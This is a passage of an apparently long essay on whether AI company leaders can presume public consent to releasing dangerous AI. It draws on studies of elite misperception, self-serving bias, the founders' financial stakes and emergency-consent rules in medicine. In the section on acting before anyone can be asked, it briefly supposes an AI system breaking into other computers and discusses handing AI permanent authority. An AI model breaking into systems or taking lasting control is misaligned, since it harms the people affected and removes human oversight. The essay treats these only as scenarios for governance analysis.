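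People can also overestimate how much others disagree with them. This is more likely when they see the others as very different from themselves and rely on a stereotype. A leader who thinks the public is ignorant and afraid of technology might underestimate how many people would accept a release. Setting aside his own opinion could make this mistake worse.

### Officials and executives whom nobody elected

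The closest match to lab leaders and appointed officials is the group of American elites surveyed by the political scientists Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira. Their 2021 paper, *Political Elites Are More Supportive of Progressive Policies Than the Average Voter*, used a survey of more than 3,500 people to compare elites' opinions with voters'. Their 2024 article, *The People Think What I Think*, examined how well unelected elites knew what the public wanted.

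Society Today's *Egocentrism in Politics* surveyed elites, including officials, judges, lobbyists, journalists and business leaders, on their own views of ten policies, such as a wealth tax and a carbon tax, and their estimates of public support for each. It received answers from 3,743 people, 5% of those invited. A separate survey asked 1,098 likely voters about the same policies. The elites' estimates were off by 13.7 points on average.

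In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* (2024), Furnas said that elites overestimated public support for policies they strongly favoured by about 12 points, and underestimated it about as much for policies they strongly opposed. An error of that size could make a policy with 40% support appear to have majority support.

The pattern was much the same in every profession and in both parties, and it was no weaker among people such as law clerks and political journalists, whose jobs require them to set party politics aside. But projection can't explain every error, because Democratic and Republican elites both overestimated support for a carbon tax and underestimated support for a wealth tax.

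One possible problem is that a progressive think tank, Data for Progress, conducted the survey of voters. In *A Comment on "The People Think What I Think"* (2024), Baldwin, Becker and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different national survey from the same period. The main results largely held up, with errors of about ten points among elites who felt strongly about a policy. The low response rate is harder to address, because the 95% who did not reply may know the public better or worse than those who did.

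The sample included top executives and heads of government affairs at companies, which makes it more relevant to AI than surveys of legislators. Furnas suggests unelected elites lack the calls, letters and public meetings through which politicians hear from citizens. He also thinks educated people may be better at inventing reasons for what they already believe. Both points probably apply to lab leaders, who spend much of their time with people who chose to work on AI or invest in it.

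The elites in this study were estimating opinions on familiar policies, and they could have looked up polls on many of them. A lab leader has to estimate what people would think about an unfamiliar choice after learning facts that most of them have never heard, so he is unlikely to do better. He also has something to gain from believing that the public is on his side, and the policy studies weren't designed to measure how such an incentive affects estimates.

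### AI models that imitate people

If people are so bad at predicting what others want, an AI system might make those predictions for them. Yudkowsky imagined giving this task to a machine far more intelligent than people. In *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, suggested starting with existing language models and using them to simulate public deliberation. Small groups would discuss questions about values, and a model would learn from those discussions to imitate similar ones on new questions.

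Leike presented the idea as a step towards Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. He had in mind questions such as whether a chatbot should refuse to tell a racist joke and which drugs are safe enough to approve. He wrote that the idea was his own and did not necessarily reflect OpenAI's views or plans.

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then gave a language model each transcript and had it predict that person's answers to a long-running social survey. The model matched about 69% of people's answers. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their own earlier answers. The reported accuracy of 85% is the first figure divided by the second.

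Dividing the model's accuracy by people's own consistency is reasonable, since we can hardly expect a model to predict people's answers better than they repeat them. But the inconsistency matters for hypothetical consent. If people change about a fifth of their answers within two weeks, without learning anything in particular, some questions may have no stable answer to predict.

A 2025 study by Tianyi Peng and colleagues at Columbia University had less encouraging results. They built "digital twins", models that imitate individuals, from people's answers to earlier surveys, then compared the twins with the same people in 19 new studies. They measured accuracy by correlation, which is 1 if the twins' answers rise and fall exactly with people's and 0 if they are unrelated. The average was about 0.2, so the twins captured only about 4% of the variation between people. Both tests used older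 models, and newer ones may do better.

The twins' answers also varied less than people's, so a simulated public of this kind would probably contain too few people with unusual views, such as a religious objection to powerful machines. This matters a great deal if the purpose is to find out whether anyone strongly objects to a risk of death, though it may not matter to a company that wants to know how the average customer will respond to an advertisement.

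Accuracy about individuals is also different from accuracy about a group. Suppose 60 out of 100 people would accept a release, and a model is wrong about 30 of the 100. If it misjudges 15 supporters and 15 opponents, it gives the correct total of 60. If it mistakes 30 opponents for supporters, it puts support at 90. The model is right about 70% of the people in both cases. A lab leader who wants to know what the majority thinks therefore needs to know whether the errors cancel out, as well as how often the model is right.

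Errors in predicting what people want may not cancel out if a model starts from the wrong assumptions about a whole society. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by the political theorist Hélène Landemore, cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared the apparent values of 25 leading AI models with survey answers from 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average person's, and in some cases more secular or more individualist than those of any society. The investigation examined the models' own leanings, and a model might still imitate other people well when asked to. But where it has little information about someone, such as a farmer in Bangladesh, its predictions could easily reflect its own leanings instead.

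### Survey answers and informed judgments

In all of these tests, a prediction counts as accurate if it matches what people say when asked. Like a poll, an accurate prediction shows what people think now, not what they would think if informed. The leader could tell the model to imagine that everyone understood AI, but he couldn't check the result by surveying people who don't understand it.

One way to check decision-makers' predictions is to brief a representative group of people and let them discuss the issue, as in the deliberative polls that the political scientist James Fishkin developed. The organisers poll the group both before and after the discussion (Revel and Pénigaud, *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, 2025).

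A good test of simulated consent would be to publish a model's prediction of the second poll before the event, then check whether it was more accurate than a simple rule, such as assuming that nobody will change their mind. If the model passed this test on many subjects, its predictions about AI would deserve some trust. But most subjects involve nothing like a risk of extinction, so a good record on pensions or housing would be only modest evidence that the model can predict views on AI.

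The second poll would still depend on what the organisers put in the briefing and which options they offered. Revel and Pénigaud conclude that no collective will exists independently of the procedures people use to find it. Polls, discussions and AI summaries can each give a reasonable but different picture of what a society wants. If Revel and Pénigaud are right, a model can accurately predict the result of a particular procedure, but there may be no further fact about what humanity wants for it to predict.

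This conclusion is more convincing when opinion is closely divided than when it is lopsided. If 95% of people rejected a release in every poll, assembly and simulation, a leader could know what the public wanted. But a leader could learn little from a simulation that showed 55% in favour, because a different briefing or a third option might reverse the result.

### Why a correct prediction is not a vote

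In Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), which Revel and Pénigaud discuss, a computer called Multivac has replaced elections. It chooses one citizen, interviews him briefly, and decides who should run the country. Even if Multivac always picked the candidate who would have won an election, many people would think that the citizens had lost something.

People whose wishes are predicted correctly would still lose the power to make the decision. A television network may correctly predict the winner of an election from exit polls, but the candidate wins because of the votes. Even if the network were right every time, that would be no reason to stop counting votes, because a vote is an act by citizens that can give a government a mandate, while a prediction is only information about what they would do.

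People can also react to a prediction about them. If a company announced that its model expected them to accept a release, some might look harder at the risks, or refuse because they disliked its presumption. Dostoevsky's narrator in *Notes from Underground* exaggerates when he suspects that people would stop wanting things altogether if someone found a formula for what they want. But voters can read a forecast and then prove it wrong, which people can't do if a company acts on its forecast without asking them.

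People can check whether a model predicts their votes perfectly only by voting, at least often enough to establish the model's record. This weakens the argument, which someone who cares only about results may make, that a perfect prediction would give people what they want without a vote. And for anyone who shares Enoch's view of sovereignty, it matters that people have the final say, even when someone else already knows what they will decide.

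In medicine, too, the right to decide does not depend on accurate prediction. Relatives wrongly predict what patients would choose in about a third of cases, yet hospitals still ask them to decide. Shalowitz and colleagues concluded that relatives' accuracy could not justify this practice, and that researchers should look for other benefits to patients and families. Some patients, for example, may want their children to decide. If the right to decide belonged to the best predictor, a hospital whose computer predicted a man's wishes better than his daughter did could overrule her, even if he had appointed her to decide for him. The leader of an AI lab has a weaker claim to decide for others than she does, because nobody has appointed him to do so and there is no evidence that he predicts people's choices any better.

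Revel and Pénigaud want AI estimates of public opinion to guide decisions without being binding. A simulation could show a company which objections to expect, or help citizens discover that they agree with people they thought were opponents. It could also help organisers decide which questions to put to the public.

Landemore proposes asking people directly, through the AI systems they already use. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach roughly a billion people a month. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries within a week, mostly about how they used AI and their hopes for it. Landemore would start with a much larger consultation than this, on what AI should and should never do. Online discussions between people would follow, then citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums. A global assembly could use their results to revise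 the first draft.

She accepts that the first stage would have limited legitimacy, because users may not represent humanity and the companies' models would summarise the answers. People without internet access would have no say until the later stages. But the plan weakens the excuse that a company has to guess what people want because it can't reach the public. A leader who can put a question to a billion people could at least ask them about the release before relying on a prediction of their answer.

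## How self-interest distorts judgments about what others would accept

Officials and lobbyists misjudge public support even for policies that would bring them little or no personal gain. A lab leader who predicts that people would accept an AI release is in a worse position to judge, because he profits from the release even if he is wrong.

The self-interest objection is that someone who gains from an option will sincerely overestimate how far others would agree to it. His belief that they would agree is therefore weak evidence that they would, though it may be correct.

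### How much a biased opinion is worth

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is an even chance that informed people would accept a release. An impartial judge of public opinion is right 75% of the time, whichever answer is true. A leader who would gain from the release is more inclined to conclude that people would accept it. The leader reaches that conclusion 95% of the time when it is true and 70% of the time when it is false. If the judge concludes that people would accept the release, the chance that they would rises from 50% to 75%. If the leader concludes the same, it rises only to about 58%.

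| Who gives the opinion | If the opinion is "people would accept", the chance that it is right | If the opinion is "people would refuse", the chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial judge | 75% | 75% |
| Leader who gains from a release | 58% | 86% |

If the leader concludes that people would accept, the probability that they would rises only slightly above the even chance we started with. But if he concludes that they would refuse, his opinion is stronger evidence than the impartial judge's, because he would rarely reach that conclusion without good reason. A leader's doubts about his own product therefore deserve more attention than his confidence in it.

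In *Federalist* No. 10 (1787), James Madison wrote that nobody may judge his own cause, "because his interest would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity." He applied this to legislators, who in effect judge their own case when the creditors and debtors among them vote on a law about debts. He hoped that a large republic would contain so many different interests that no single one could easily prevail, and he didn't expect wise statesmen to solve the problem. The heads of a few AI companies, by contrast, have much the same interests.

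In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill used Jeremy Bentham's phrase "sinister interests" for interests that conflict with the general good. He doubted that even one leading member of either House of Parliament saw any sense in the workers' side of a strike, though he did not think members meant to sacrifice workers' interests to their own. Mill also thought that power makes a person's own interests seem more important to him, which would apply even to a leader who had no sinister interests when he started.

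### Students on opposite sides of a lawsuit

Researchers can test whether self-interest changes people's judgment by giving them the same facts and choosing at random who gains. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues did this with a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist demanded $100,000 from a car driver. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the procedure. Pairs of students played the two sides, read the same 27 pages of testimony, and had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. If they failed, the driver had to pay what a real judge had awarded after reading the same material, and both sides paid legal fees.

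Before negotiating, each student guessed the judge's award and said what a neutral third party would consider fair. Students earned a small bonus if their guess was within $5,000 of the true award of $30,560. A lab leader faces much the same task when he predicts what people with no share in his profits would accept.

In the 1995 version of the experiment, half of the pairs learned their sides before reading the case. On average, the motorcyclists in these pairs guessed about $18,600 more than the drivers, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. The other pairs learned their sides only after reading the case and making their guesses. Their average gap was about $6,900, and only 6% failed to settle. That gap must have been chance, because nobody yet knew which side to favour. According to Landeo's *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (2014), the researchers' explanation is that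 people who know their side interpret the facts in its favour, even when they have the same information as their opponents.

People can favour themselves while relying on reasonable principles. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an earlier study of fair pay. Participants heard that one person had earned $25 for seven hours' work, and were asked what another person should get for working ten. They said $35.24 on average if they had done the ten hours themselves, but $30.29 if someone else had. The same hourly rate for both would give $35.71, and equal pay would give $25. Both ideas of fairness are reasonable, and people moved towards the hourly rate when it paid them more. A leader could do the same when choosing a rule for combining people's views. Majority voting and comparing the strongest objections are both defensible, and he may find whichever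 one favours a release more convincing.

The size of the effect in the lawsuit experiment is uncertain. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 study in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their sides early again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful. That seems generous, though they found that biased weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the whole difference in settlements, as the original explanation implies.

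Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, found a strong bias in a larger experiment, in which 391 law students acted out a Supreme Court case about insider trading. Each student was randomly assigned to argue for one side or play a judge, and almost all of them took their assigned role. Afterwards, in an anonymous survey, they predicted how the real Court would decide. More than half of the students who had represented the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those who had represented its opponent. Most had known their role for 40 minutes or less.

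These students had nothing to gain from their predictions, and the argument was already over, so Spamann calls the bias "role-induced" instead of self-serving. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* suggests that it could arise because arguments a person has made for one side come to mind more easily when he later tries to be neutral. A leader who has spent years telling investors and recruits that the world will welcome his product would probably still believe it after selling his shares.

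Most of the people in these experiments were students playing for small sums or marks. A leader with billions of dollars at stake has more reason to be careful, but also more reason to believe what suits him. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews some evidence from real negotiations, in a study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Both sides used salaries in comparable districts to argue about fair pay, but the districts that the unions considered comparable paid more, on average, than those the boards chose. Autor points out that this was not an experiment, and that negotiators may have given strategic answers they did not believe.

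### Choosing not to find out

People can also protect a convenient belief by avoiding evidence against it. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested this with a game in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). In the first version, players could either take $6 and leave a stranger $1 or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. About three-quarters chose the equal split.

In the second version, the player still got $6 from one option and $5 from the other, but didn't know which option was better for the stranger. Players could find out for free by pressing a button, but 44% did not. When the payments were in fact the same as in the first version, only 38% chose the equal split. Many players avoided information that would have led them to choose fairly.

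The study was small, but others have found the same pattern. Linh Vu and colleagues combined the results of such experiments in *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), which covered more than 6,500 participants. About 40% avoided the information, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid it than when everyone received it. Some may have avoided it out of laziness. In a 2014 study by Zachary Grossman, 45% stayed ignorant when they had to click to get the information, but only 3% did when they had to click to avoid it.

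A leader has little incentive to commission a survey on how much risk people would accept, since a bad result would make a release harder to justify. One who has never commissioned such a survey may still have innocent reasons, such as a lack of time. Grossman's result suggests that an easy improvement would be to have an outside body consult the public before every major release unless the leader publicly refuses.

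### What the decision-makers stand to gain

Anthropic's founders have the best-documented financial stakes, because the company had to disclose them when it sold shares to the public. Each of the seven held about 240 million shares before the sale, Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026). The shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November 2026, their first day of trading, according to Cameron (2026) in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. At that price, each founder's holding was worth roughly $23 billion, before any sales. Cameron also cites estimates that nearly every employee became a millionaire, and that up to 2,800 of some 5,300 had holdings worth more than $10 million.

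OpenAI has not sold shares to the public, so estimates of its leaders' wealth are rougher. Forbes put the fortune of its president, Greg Brockman, at $25.5 billion, according to Park's *Chi è Greg Brockman, il cofondatore di OpenAI* (2026). He holds a little under 3% of the company, and Sam Altman has no direct stake, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman身家255亿美元首次进入福布斯美国富豪榜前50* (2026), which is based on the Forbes list. In 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, Brockman asked himself in his diary what would bring him a billion dollars. He later testified that he had wanted the effort he put into OpenAI to be worth something. People can want a reward for their work and also want to benefit humanity, but wanting the reward makes it harder to judge what would benefit humanity.

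Even the nonprofit that controls OpenAI would lose if the company did badly. It held shares and share rights worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*. Its directors can't keep this money for themselves, but a long delay could leave them with much less to give away.

Competition gives leaders another reason to favour release. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's filing for its share sale, puts its promised spending on computing at roughly $800 billion. On his reading, Anthropic plans to use AI to build better AI, expects to lose to its rivals if this fails, and will slow down only if the whole industry does. A leader in that position would have a strong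 motive not to believe that the public wanted him to wait ten years.

Even a leader without shares, such as Altman, would gain a place in history if he brought superintelligence into the world, and unlike shares, he can't give that away. If he waits ten years, that place may go to a rival or to his own successor. He may also want to prove that his career was worthwhile, particularly if friends have told him it was dangerous.

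Officials have their own reasons to favour a release. AI investment can lift the economy before an election, and people in the industry pay for campaigns. In 2025 Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political group that supports President Trump. Officials also want their country to be ahead in AI, and in July 2025 the Trump administration titled its AI plan *Winning the Race*. An official who sees AI as a race may sincerely believe that the whole world would want America to win, though the farmer in Bangladesh may not care which country wins.

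Self-interest can also make officials too cautious. Voters would blame an official for a disaster he allowed, but few would know which patients a cure he blocked could have saved. He might therefore overestimate how many people would want to wait.

### Critics who discount what leaders say

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further than the self-interest objection. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they advise policymakers who believe the danger is real not to give the heads of AI companies any influence. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt, and they expect these executives to object loudly to any plan that would work. They accept that the executives are competent managers, but don't think such people should have a veto over efforts to shut down their own work. They say policymakers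 should instead consult independent researchers, or business leaders with nothing at stake.

Yudkowsky and Soares also accuse most lab heads of dishonesty, citing public reports and their own private dealings. That charge needs its own evidence, and the case against a veto doesn't depend on it. But "no sway" is too strong if it means ignoring what lab leaders know. Courts hear evidence from both parties without letting either decide the case, and governments could hear from the leaders of AI companies on the same terms.

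Critics on the other side distrust leaders who ask for rules. *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation*, a column in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that regulation would help Anthropic because rich companies can afford to comply and new competitors can't. In February 2026, Dario Amodei denied a commercial motive, saying that "warning about risks is not in our commercial interest," as Angelo reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*.

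This disagreement matters because an opinion is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interest, as in the example with invented figures. Amodei's warnings are therefore stronger evidence than a neutral person's would be if he is right, and weaker if the magazine is. Who is right probably depends on the rule. A costly licence for every developer would protect Anthropic from start-ups, whereas California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. His warnings may also help sales by making the product sound powerful, or hurt them by frightening customers. Whatever his motives, independent pollsters have asked Americans whether they want safety rules, and most do.

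### What leaders can say in reply

The leader in the release case would also die if the system killed everyone, which gives him a good reason to estimate the danger accurately. Airline passengers are similarly right to take comfort from having the pilot on board, but they would take less comfort if the pilot alone would receive $20 billion for landing on time. A leader who badly wants to release a system may persuade himself that the danger is small. The 20% estimate could then be too low, and his own exposure to the risk would not correct it.

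Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. This makes greed a less plausible explanation of what they do, but it doesn't remove their financial interest. At the first day's closing price, each founder would keep shares worth more than $4.5 billion, so a 10% rise would be worth over $450 million to each. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, notes that the company's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. A founder could give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how the group casts its 50.1% of the shareholder vote.

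Generosity can bias people too. A founder who plans to spend billions on curing malaria has an admirable reason to want a high share price, so he may find it even harder than a greedy founder would to notice how that wish affects his judgment.

Leaders can also point out that their critics have interests. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell and a reputation that depends on AI being dangerous. Campaign groups raise money by warning of disaster, and a magazine that has long opposed regulation would find it awkward to praise some. Their claims about what the public would refuse should also be trusted less, but this doesn't make the leaders' claims more reliable. In the lawsuit experiment, the researchers needed a judge because both sides were biased. The critics also can't release anything, so their mistakes do less direct harm, though a campaign that wrongly delayed a cure could lead to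 many deaths.

The best reply is that having a motive to believe something doesn't show that the belief is false. If a surgeon who earns a fee for each operation says you need one, you can show the X-ray to another surgeon, and the fee no longer matters much. Likewise, a leader who publishes a good survey of informed people has given everyone evidence they can check. The objection still applies to whatever depends on his own judgment. In the release case, his entire claim that people would agree depends on his judgment, because he has asked nobody and has no survey.

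### Testing the remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and Anthropic's share sale has already forced its founders to reveal their holdings. But Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Don Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosure can backfire. In their experiment, people saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance, then guessed the coins' value with help from advisers who had looked at the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

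Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those whose pay depended on a high guess suggested about $20 when the guessers didn't know of this conflict of interest, and about $24 when they did. Guessers who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough, and earned less than those who didn't know. Cain and colleagues think disclosure made advisers feel free to exaggerate, and also led them to aim higher to offset the discount they expected.

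In a later study, *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. When advisers had to disclose the conflict, most avoided it, and their advice improved. Disclosure may therefore help most before a leader accepts shares. It does much less once he has them, because the public knows to discount his opinion but not by how much.

A stronger remedy is recusal, which means handing the decision to someone without a stake. Trust law has a related rule against conflicts of interest, and American federal judges must withdraw from a case if they own even one share in a company that is a party to it. But a chief executive of an AI company would achieve little by stepping aside for a deputy, who probably owns shares too, so someone outside the company would have to decide. Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint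 most of the board, with trustees who were meant to have no financial interest. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing, however, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Independent reviewers could check a leader's claim about what others would accept without taking over the decision. They would need to have no shares in the company and no prospect of future work from it. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* gives the example of an auditor who tells a client why it should keep her firm and then has to report on whether the client will survive. A public body could avoid this problem by choosing and paying the reviewers. Even impartial reviewers tend to assume that others share their views, so they should examine the leader's evidence about public opinion rather than replace his guess with their own.

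A leader can also record his judgments before he knows which answer would benefit him. In the 1995 lawsuit study, people who made their guesses before learning their sides had no side to favour. A lab leader already knows that he runs an AI company, but he can state publicly, before a system exists, the highest risk of extinction he thinks people would accept. If he says 5% and the finished system's risk turns out to be 20%, he could still revise his figure, but everyone would see the change, and he would struggle to explain why people would now accept four times the risk.

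Comparing a leader's recorded predictions with survey results can also reveal bias. Suppose he predicts public support for ten AI policies that would help his company, and an independent group then surveys informed people about each one. If his errors were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that he overestimated support all ten times would be 1 in 1,024. Ten overestimates would therefore be good evidence of bias, though they wouldn't show whether it came from his shares in the company or from the people he spends time with.

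Arguing the other side has the best experimental support of any remedy a leader could try alone. Babcock and colleagues ran the lawsuit experiment again with 49 pairs of business students, and asked about half of them to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing the award. The two sides' guesses differed by $21,783 without the list and $4,676 with it. The smaller gap could not be distinguished from zero in a group of that size. Nine of the 26 pairs without the list failed to settle, compared with one of the 23 pairs with it.

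Weaker versions of this remedy don't seem to work. In earlier research by the same group, telling people about self-serving bias had no effect, because they expected it to affect their opponents but not themselves. Spamann reminded some of his students that he now wanted their opinion as neutral observers, and detected no difference in their predictions. People apparently have to write out specific objections, and the evidence that this works comes from one small study of students, who might have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

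The leader in the release case could therefore write the strongest argument that informed people would refuse consent, and publish it beside his own view. He would probably think of the healthy man of thirty who has little to gain from haste. He is less likely to think of objections that have never occurred to anyone he works with, and would have to learn those by asking the people who hold them.

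## Acting before anyone can be asked

A lab leader could admit that self-interest affects his judgment and still argue that he has to rely on that judgment, because he has no way to ask anyone else. An AI system may start to misbehave in the middle of the night, some facts about it may be too dangerous to publish, or a less scrupulous rival may release its own system while he is still holding hearings. On this argument, a trustee has to act on his guess about what people would accept, even if the guess is poor.

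Medicine already relies on such guesses, as when a doctor gives blood to an unconscious patient. Researchers who test new treatments on such patients have a weaker justification, because they also want to learn something. In the United States they must follow written rules, which provide a test of the argument from urgency.

### Research on patients who can't consent

Patients in cardiac arrest can't agree to join a trial, but doctors need trials to find out which treatments work on them. In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent*, created a "narrow exception" to the consent requirement. Over the next two decades the exception allowed more than 40 trials, which enrolled over 45,000 people, as Feldman, Hey and colleagues (2019) report in *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials*.

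An ethics committee decides whether a trial qualifies, and a doctor who isn't taking part in the trial must agree. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* sets these main conditions:

- The patients' lives are already in danger, and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory.
- The patients are too ill to consent, the treatment can't wait for someone who could legally consent for them, and researchers can't tell in advance who will need it.
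- The treatment might directly benefit the patients themselves. Animal studies and other earlier research support this, and the risks are reasonable given how ill the patients are.
- Researchers consult representatives of the communities from which the patients will come.
- They publish the plan, its risks and its expected benefits before the trial, and the results afterwards.
- An independent committee monitors the data.
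- While there is still time for the treatment to work, researchers try to reach a legal representative who can consent or, failing that, a relative who can object.

Researchers must also tell the patient or the family about the trial as soon as they can, and the patient may then leave at any time. So researchers can't rely on a guess alone, because the rules also require them to ask the community before the trial, try to ask relatives during the emergency, and let the patient decide about anything later.

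In practice the consultation is often weak. Feldman and colleagues collected surveys of 42,448 people from 27 trials. In these surveys, 73% would have accepted being enrolled themselves, but only 58% approved of the exception in principle. Men made up 66% of the people in such trials but 43% of those surveyed, and African Americans made up 29% of participants whose race was known but 16% of those surveyed. Approval was lower in surveys that included more members of these two groups, so the totals probably exaggerate support among the people most likely to end up in a trial. An AI company that consulted mainly its keenest users would exaggerate support in the same way.

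### The PolyHeme trial

PolyHeme was a blood substitute that Northfield Laboratories made from expired human blood. In the mid-2000s the company tested it under the emergency exception on injured patients who were losing blood. Ambulance crews gave them either PolyHeme or salt water, chosen at random. In hospital, the salt-water group received ordinary blood, while the others continued to receive PolyHeme instead, up to six units over 12 hours. Staff tried to get consent at the hospital, but patients stayed in the trial if nobody gave or refused it.

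Three bioethicists, Kenneth Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson, supported research under the exception but objected to the hospital phase. Ambulances carried no blood, so patients there had no satisfactory treatment. Hospitals did have blood, and the bioethicists argued that the exception stopped applying as soon as a patient could receive it. They didn't claim that blood was better than PolyHeme. Nobody knew, and that was a good reason to run a trial on people who had agreed to it. They also suspected that the 12 hours imitated the situation of wounded soldiers far from a hospital, in which case civilians were bearing extra risk to benefit other people.

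Some ethics committees had refused to approve the trial, but the bioethicists could not get a list of the other committees in time to warn them. They published an open letter instead, and Senator Charles Grassley forwarded it to the FDA with a letter asking officials to address it (Grassley, 2006). Defenders of the trial, whose case Apte summarises, replied that researchers can't test an emergency treatment properly without suspending consent for a long time, because most of the patients who need it are incapacitated. That may be true, but the exception depends on what the patient needs rather than what the study needs.

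Within 30 days, 13.4% of the PolyHeme group and 9.6% of the other group had died, a difference that could have been due to chance. The median journey to hospital took 26 minutes, according to *Hemoglobin-based oxygen carrier*, so patients spent most of the 12 hours in a hospital that had blood. The FDA refused to approve PolyHeme in 2009 and Northfield went bankrupt, according to *Hemoglobin-Based Oxygen Carriers*. The bioethicists' objection would have been equally valid if PolyHeme had saved lives. The emergency justified the ambulance phase, but the company applied the same justification to the time in hospital, when a standard treatment was available.

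### Three decisions about AI

No law applies these rules to AI, but we can use their conditions to judge how well an appeal to urgency fits a decision. The table compares halting a system that is misbehaving now, releasing the system in the release case, and giving AI permanent authority over society.

| Condition | Halting a misbehaving system | The release case | Permanent authority for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
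| Lives are already in danger | Yes, from the system itself | Sick people's are, but healthy people's aren't | Only if there is some separate crisis |
| There is no time to ask | Often only minutes | The alternative is a ten-year wait | A permanent change can wait for a vote |
| The people affected may benefit directly | Nearly everyone | Some, but many would do better to wait | Possibly, but people not yet born are affected too |
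| Somebody independent can monitor and stop it | Yes | Perhaps not after the release | Not if the transfer is really permanent |
| People can withdraw later | The company can restart the system | Not if it kills them | No |

Suppose a company discovers that one of its AI systems is breaking into other computers. The danger exists whatever the company decides, and shutting the system down protects nearly everyone. But a shutdown can also harm people, such as patients in a hospital that relies on the system. The company should therefore consult its users about shutdowns in advance and publish a plan, as medical researchers have to do before a trial.

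Permission to halt the system lasts only until the company can ask people what to do next. If an overnight halt becomes a ten-year delay, the emergency has passed while the woman of eighty is still waiting, and the halt starts to resemble the hospital phase of the PolyHeme trial.

The release case fits the conditions much less well. A 20% risk of death might be reasonable for the woman of eighty, whose life is already in danger, but it is hard to justify for the healthy man of thirty. The leader also expects further research to make the system safer, so he is like a researcher who wants to skip the animal tests. And there is time to ask the public, since a serious consultation might take a year.

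A real emergency could strengthen the case for using the system. If a new plague were killing millions and only this system could design a vaccine in time, the leader might have to act before any vote. Even then, he could keep the system under guard while it designed the vaccine, without releasing the system to everyone.

Permanent authority for AI fits the emergency exception worst, because it would outlast any emergency. A government under missile attack might let an AI system run its air defences for an hour, since people react too slowly, but the attack wouldn't justify leaving the system in charge after the missiles had stopped. The exception exists because some patients can't speak for themselves, and it lets them leave the trial once they can. It therefore can't support permanently taking the final say away from people.

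The release may still be the more dangerous decision, since it could kill everyone. But if it goes well, people might be able to regulate the system or switch it off, whereas they could not end a permanent transfer of authority even if it went well.

### Secrets and rivals

William Saunders worked for three years on the OpenAI teams that studied how to control advanced AI. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he uses lessons from the atomic bomb to argue that decision-makers should seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that circumstances allow. For a risk to the whole world, he would ideally involve people outside the United States and measure public opinion as well as consult governments. At least, he says, people without a conflict of interest should take part. He accepts that lack of time or the danger of leaks can limit how many people a company consults.

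Saunders thinks, however, that keeping secrets from a legislature needs an extremely strong reason, and that a fear of leaks to an enemy should rest on current intelligence about a specific threat. Decision-makers can also ask about hypothetical situations before they arise, without revealing what a company has built. A lab could have asked the public five years ago how much risk would be acceptable from a system like the one in the release case.

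This principle's weak point is the phrase "as is possible under the circumstances", because the leader would judge what was possible, whereas in medical research an ethics committee does. Saunders saw this problem at OpenAI. He writes that when the company was drafting its Preparedness Framework, a senior executive asked Saunders whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release a system at the "Critical" level of risk. He and others pressed OpenAI to promise not to release such a system unless the company could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI made that promise. But the chief executive kept the final say, and nobody outside the company had a clear role. Saunders later resigned, partly over how the company made decisions.

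The argument from rivals is that a leader should take a risk he would otherwise refuse because somebody worse will take it if he doesn't. Suppose a rival's system would carry a 30% risk of killing everyone. Let q be the chance that the rival releases it during the ten-year delay, and suppose that the leader would then keep his own system back. If he waits, the total risk is

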